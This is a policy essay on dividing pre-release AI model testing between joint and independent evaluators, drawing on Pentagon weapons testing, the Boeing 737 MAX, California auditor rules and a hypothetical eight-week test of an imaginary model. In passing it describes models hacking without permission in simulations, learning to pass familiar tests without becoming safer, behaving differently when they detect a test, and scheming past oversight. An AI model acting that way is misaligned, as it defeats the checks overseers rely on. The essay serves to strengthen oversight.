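Embedded evaluators can learn a lot about a model but can't block its release, and developers might share less with them if evaluators had that power. Dividing the work could avoid this problem by having some evaluators help the developer and others produce the results that decide whether the model is released. There are at least four ways to divide the work: by time, team, type of risk, or stage of release.

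### Joint testing, then an independent test

In one design, evaluators and the developer look for flaws together while the model is still in development, as UK AISI and OpenAI did in 2025. The developer then freezes a candidate for release, including its safeguards. A separate evaluator, which the developer didn't choose, tests that version against a release rule set in advance.

The developer can be open about flaws during the joint phase because admitting one doesn't block the release and there is still time to fix it. The independent test then shows whether the fixes work against people who didn't help design them.

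The design fails if the joint and independent phases use similar tests, because the developer can train its model to handle the tests it saw in the joint phase. It also fails if the joint phase overruns and the independent evaluator has to hurry. The joint team's notes would save the evaluator time, but the evaluator should read them only after its own first search.

### How the Pentagon tests weapons

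The US military has long tested weapons in roughly this way. A contractor and the military office buying the weapon first test it together, often with troops who will use it. Military testers then run an operational test in realistic conditions. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group POGO, explains that this test assesses whether the weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. Federal law largely bars the contractor's employees from running the operational test.

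A separate office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees these tests. Congress created it in 1983, and the president nominates its director, subject to Senate confirmation, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The Pentagon normally can't put a major weapon into full production until the operational test is over and the director has reported on it. Other officials make the final decision and can approve production despite a bad result, but they can't skip the test. American AI developers, by contrast, can release a model without such a test.

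In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He wrote in his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that the office had redundant functions that affected how quickly the military could deploy weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). POGO adds that he cut the staff by more than half and ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

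A year later GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. The office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee in 2025, and remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt in work on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff also worried that the military services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests.

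These employees had reason to dislike the cuts, but GAO also concluded that the cuts limited how deeply and widely the office could oversee testing. Hegseth weakened the testing requirement without repealing it. An AI testing agency would be even more vulnerable to such cuts under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, because developers could release their models whenever an understaffed agency missed its deadline. Lawmakers could remove that default, but then an administration could hold up every release by refusing to hire testers. Guaranteed funding, perhaps from developers' fees, would reduce both risks.

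### One team to help, another to sign off

The second way is to divide the work between two outside organisations. One helps with repairs and can work as closely with the developer as both sides like, reading internal documents and commenting on proposed fixes. The other judges whether the model meets the release rule and takes no part in the repairs. They can work at the same time, so this may be faster than running two phases in sequence.

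The main benefit is that nobody approves their own work, which UK AISI would be doing if it signed off on safeguards it had helped OpenAI strengthen.

The separation could break down because the field is small. Staff at the two organisations may be former colleagues, and a sign-off team that is lenient may expect leniency in return when the teams swap roles on the next model. The helping team might also find something alarming and tell only the developer.

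California's new registry of AI auditors could help keep auditing separate from building safeguards. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They may not evaluate their own work, including any system, control or assessment that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. The law defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so a consultancy probably couldn't have one department build a safeguard and another approve it.

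The law also bars an auditor's staff from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. Nobody can audit work for which they were materially responsible as the company's employee in the previous 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's limits, including important gaps in access, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

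A future release law could require the sign-off team to come from this registry. The registry currently covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and these audits may not involve testing an unreleased model. The state won't assign auditors to companies, and registration isn't an endorsement. It is unclear whether an evaluator that recommended a repair has "materially designed" it.

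The independent verifiers under SB 813 might make a better pool because they will have to demonstrate expertise. But the state has until January 2028 to take the first steps towards designating them, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its aircraft certification work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required, as Good Morning America explained. At Boeing, authorised employees check designs on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft better than most regulators could, but they are not independent of the company.

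Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a failed sensor set off MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports an 18-month investigation into how the FAA came to approve the design.

According to AirInsight, the committee found several cases in which Boeing's authorised employees failed to give the FAA important safety information. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing, including about MCAS activating repeatedly. Business Jet Traveler reports that the employee didn't pass these concerns on to the FAA and that Boeing didn't change the design adequately. The committee considered Boeing's failure to deal with these concerns a core contributing factor.

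Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep regulators' attention away from MCAS. If the FAA had treated it as a new function, pilots might have needed simulator training, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. CBS News reported that Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said Boeing staff had agreed at a 2013 meeting never to discuss MCAS outside the company. The committee was also concerned that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who represented the FAA.

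Besides delegation, the committee blamed poor engineering assumptions and production pressure, and found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). A separate sign-off team would have been less useful if its managers had also given in. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, which is a reason for some caution about how it assigns blame, but they drew on internal records and interviews with Boeing and FAA officials.

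The same conflict arose outside Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee describes a Mr Kucera, who had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass those tests.

An AI developer's employees or paid helpers could easily end up in the same position. Having a different team sign off would help, but only if that team learns what the helpers know. Anyone who finds a serious flaw during joint work should therefore have to report it to the sign-off team or the regulator without asking the developer first.

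### Binding thresholds for a few severe risks

A regulator could also make test results binding only for the worst risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. An independent evaluator would test for these against thresholds set in advance. Evaluators and the developer would work together to test for all other risks, and the developer would publish replies to the evaluators' advice.

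This uses independent evaluators where the developer's incentives to be careful are weakest. It also limits false alarms. Suppose each binding test wrongly fails 5% of safe models and these errors are independent. With three tests, about 14% of safe models would fail at least one. With 20 tests, about 64% would, and the regulator would have to handle many justified complaints.

But a short list leaves gaps. Reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety document pointed out that the company's framework treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks and doesn't cover a combination of the two. GPT-6 Astra's attacks in UK AISI's simulation would be similarly hard to classify, because the model was able to hack and did so without permission. A developer would argue that such a finding belonged in whichever category was only advisory. The regulator should update the list regularly, and would need a way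 to act on severe findings that didn't fit it. It should still have to publish its reasons when it does so, or this power would become a general veto.

### Staged release with a check before each stage

Developers already release some models in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with Astra, but they mostly decide for themselves when to start the next stage. In this design, an independent evaluator would have to approve each new stage. A model might go to 20 buyers with secure systems, then to several hundred, then to the public. Before each stage, the evaluator would study reports from existing users, test the current safeguards, and check that the developer had fixed earlier problems.

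The evaluator gets far more evidence, and it comes from real work, which gives models fewer signs that they are being tested. If buyers give a model 100,000 tasks and see no serious misbehaviour, the failure rate in that kind of work is probably below 0.003%, compared with about 0.1% after 3,000 clean test runs. This assumes the buyers would notice and report a failure, which is doubtful if they want to keep their early access.

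Early buyers also differ from the public. A bank is unlikely to ask for help with making a weapon, so months of peaceful use by banks provide little evidence about misuse. A model that might escape its developer's control could also do serious damage at the first stage. Staged release therefore needs a proper test before anyone outside the company gets the model. Someone also has to choose the early buyers fairly, since they get an advantage over their competitors.

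### Making the tests harder to influence

**Tests withheld from the developer** are harder to train a model to pass. The evaluator can also use them to check whether repairs made in a joint phase worked. Suppose the evaluator writes 200 scenarios and shares a randomly selected half with the developer in the joint phase. If the repaired model misbehaves in 1% of runs on the shared scenarios and 8% on the hidden ones, it has probably learned to handle the familiar scenarios without becoming much safer. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to use secure environments in which the company can't observe or influence the tests. The evaluator could deposit the hidden scenarios with the regulator beforehand to prove that it didn't change them after seeing the results.

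**Random assignment** removes evaluators' incentive to be lenient. In frontier AI, the regulator would have to draw evaluators from a short list for each speciality and exclude any with a conflict of interest. Even a draw among three biology evaluators would prevent the developer from choosing the most lenient one.

**Pooled fees** would pay these evaluators, as in the Gujarat audit experiment. Brundage and colleagues give a very uncertain estimate that a light audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, 20 audits a year would cost the pool $6 million to $12 million. The regulator could base each developer's fee on its revenue, so that no developer would save money by avoiding a test.

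**Rechecks by a second evaluator** should repeat the original tests on the same checkpoint to expose mistakes and false reports. They should also use different methods to try to elicit stronger performance from the model, which would show whether the original evaluator had tried hard enough. The regulator could choose a random share of assessments to recheck, and the developer would have to preserve the checkpoints.

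### Asking outsiders to refute a safety case

A developer can also write a safety case, a document that explains why it believes a model is safe enough, to give evaluators a specific argument to challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that the team writing the case look for weaknesses first, followed by colleagues who didn't work on it and then outsiders. The team revises the case after each round.

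*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each reviewer spent about one day a week on it for three months and had little contact with the company. DeepMind had argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it was as stealthy as the best humans and understood its own situation well enough. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

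The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither failure required deception, so a model with similar access might cause severe harm without it.

These examples show that DeepMind needed better evidence for its premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. The only support the reviewers found was a brief analogy with human employees. The examples don't fully refute DeepMind's claim, however. Both were accidents, and a model that meant to do damage might still have to hide its intentions. Knight Capital's losses also fell short of $1 billion, the reviewers' threshold for severe financial harm.

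They also found that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case or explained which teams and products its "internal deployment" included. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide whether to deploy Gemini. A regulator that wanted to rely on safety cases would have to require these details.

The whole review took about four person-months, which six people working full-time could complete in roughly three weeks. It could therefore fit into a testing window if the developer wrote the case early. But the method is still immature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that none of the research it cites on alignment safety cases had gone through formal peer review.

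### Four levels of assurance

The designs above determine who does the testing, but readers also need to know how much confidence to place in the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | Length | Access | Main work | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an interface, written reasoning, and some internal documents | Private tests of dangerous capabilities; interviews with key staff | Abilities that need expert elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
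| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some access to internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several teams | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; relevant staff and communications | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
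| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, plus tamper-evident records and physical facilities | Unannounced inspections; hardware checks; several separate audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The rules on independence also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors disclose their conflicts in the usual way. At AAL-2, they also need accreditation, cooling-off periods and income from a range of sources. From AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and might be used to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

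Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment came quickly.

A high level means that the auditor is confident in its conclusion, which could be that a company's safeguards are terrible. It gives the auditor no power over a release. Starting an independent test a month before launch leaves time to reach only AAL-1, unless the evaluator can draw on months of earlier work, such as an embedded assessment.

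### Eight weeks with an imaginary model

Suppose a developer wants to release an imaginary model, Heron, at the end of week eight, and the law requires joint testing followed by an independent test. Heron must make unauthorised attacks in fewer than 1% of runs in simulations the developer has never seen. One outside firm, the joint team, works with the developer. A regulator picks another firm at random as the independent evaluator and pays it from a common fund. No American regulator currently has these powers.

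| Week | Who tests | What each party sees | Who can delay or stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer and joint team | The joint team gets a near-final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and a list of known flaws. The independent evaluator gets a technical description and a draft safety case. | Developer |
| 2 | Developer and joint team | They share all their results. The independent evaluator prepares hidden tests. | Developer |
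| 3 | Joint team and two buyers | The buyers try the safeguarded model on their own work and report to the developer and the regulator. | Developer |
| 4 | Joint team, which retests the repairs | The joint team gives the regulator a sealed list of the flaws it found. The developer freezes the model and its safeguards. | Developer |
| 5 | Independent evaluator | The evaluator gets the frozen model, with and without safeguards, and its reasoning. The developer can't see the tests. | Developer; the evaluator can pause the clock if its access is inadequate |
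| 6 | Independent evaluator; a second evaluator repeats a fifth of the tests | The independent evaluator opens the sealed list and tries to refute the final safety case. | Developer; the evaluator can still pause the clock |
| 7 | Independent evaluator | The developer and the regulator get the findings at the same time. | Developer; a failed test also holds the release until the regulator rules |
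| 8 | Independent evaluator, which checks that the launch version is the one it tested | The regulator gets the full report and the developer's reply. The public gets a summary. | Developer or regulator |

In week seven, the evaluator finds that Heron attacks systems outside its assigned exercise in 9 of 300 simulated runs (3%). The true rate in this simulation is probably between 1.4% and 5.6%, so Heron fails. The evaluator tells the developer and the regulator the same day, and the release stops automatically. The developer gets records of a few of the failures to help it diagnose the problem, but the evaluator keeps its other scenarios secret. The developer must also restrict any internal work in which Heron could do the same thing.

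The developer then has a few days to dispute the finding. It might argue that Heron attacked only because it detected that the simulation was fake. The second evaluator runs a more realistic simulation, and the regulator publishes its ruling and the reasons for it. If the finding stands, the joint team returns to help fix the problem.

If the developer can stop the attacks with a better monitor, the independent evaluator can test the monitor on new scenarios and repeat a sample of its earlier tests. The evaluator needs about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%. Heron might then come out in week 10. If the developer has to retrain the model, the evaluator must repeat all three weeks of testing, because retraining could have changed anything. With a week for the dispute, two for retraining and one for the final decision, the launch would move to week 14. The regulator could meanwhile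 let buyers use a version without internet access, if the evaluator agreed that this removed the danger.

A result of 2 failures in 300 runs would be harder to interpret, because the true failure rate could be above or below the limit. The rule should require more runs in such cases, since the parties would otherwise have to argue about the result a week before the launch.

### Objections

There may be **too few qualified evaluators** to do all this. If developers release 20 frontier models a year, and each needs separate three-week tests for cyber, biology and behaviour, the testing would take 180 team-weeks. A team that spends half of a 48-week year building new tests has 24 weeks left to run them, so eight teams could cover the independent work. But many existing evaluation organisations lack the necessary skills or already have other work, and launches tend to come close together.

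Lead evaluators can fill some gaps by hiring specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors without leading an audit. Still, the objection is strong for now. A regulator could start with a binding test for one severe risk and add others as the field grows.

**Duplicated cost** is a weaker objection. Two light audits would cost roughly $600,000 to $1.2 million, which is little for a company raising billions. The weeks of delay would probably cost the company much more. Some duplication is also useful, because comparing two separate teams' findings helps show how many flaws remain. The teams could share computing infrastructure and the developer's documents while searching for flaws separately.

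**Leaks** become more likely as more people handle an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean teams" used in company mergers, which examine a rival's secrets but stay out of decisions where that information could create a conflict. Developers could also give each evaluator only the access it needs. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that protects both the model and the tests inside secure hardware, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Until this works at full scale, the most sensitive testing probably has to happen on the developer's premises.

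The most serious objection is that responsibility would be divided. After a disaster, the developer could say that its model had passed, the evaluator that it had tested only what the rule required, and the regulator that it had relied on the experts. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," DeFazio said, as quoted by Good Morning America.

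Each party needs a duty that it can't pass on to others. One lead evaluator should sign the findings and answer for any subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that requiring lead auditors to sign their work has improved financial audits. The regulator should answer for its decision to clear or block the model. The developer should stay liable for harm even if the model passed every test.

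California considered a different approach to liability in an early version of SB 813. In certain lawsuits, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers a good reason to volunteer for testing, but also a reason to look for the easiest certificate. Lawmakers removed the provision before the bill passed.
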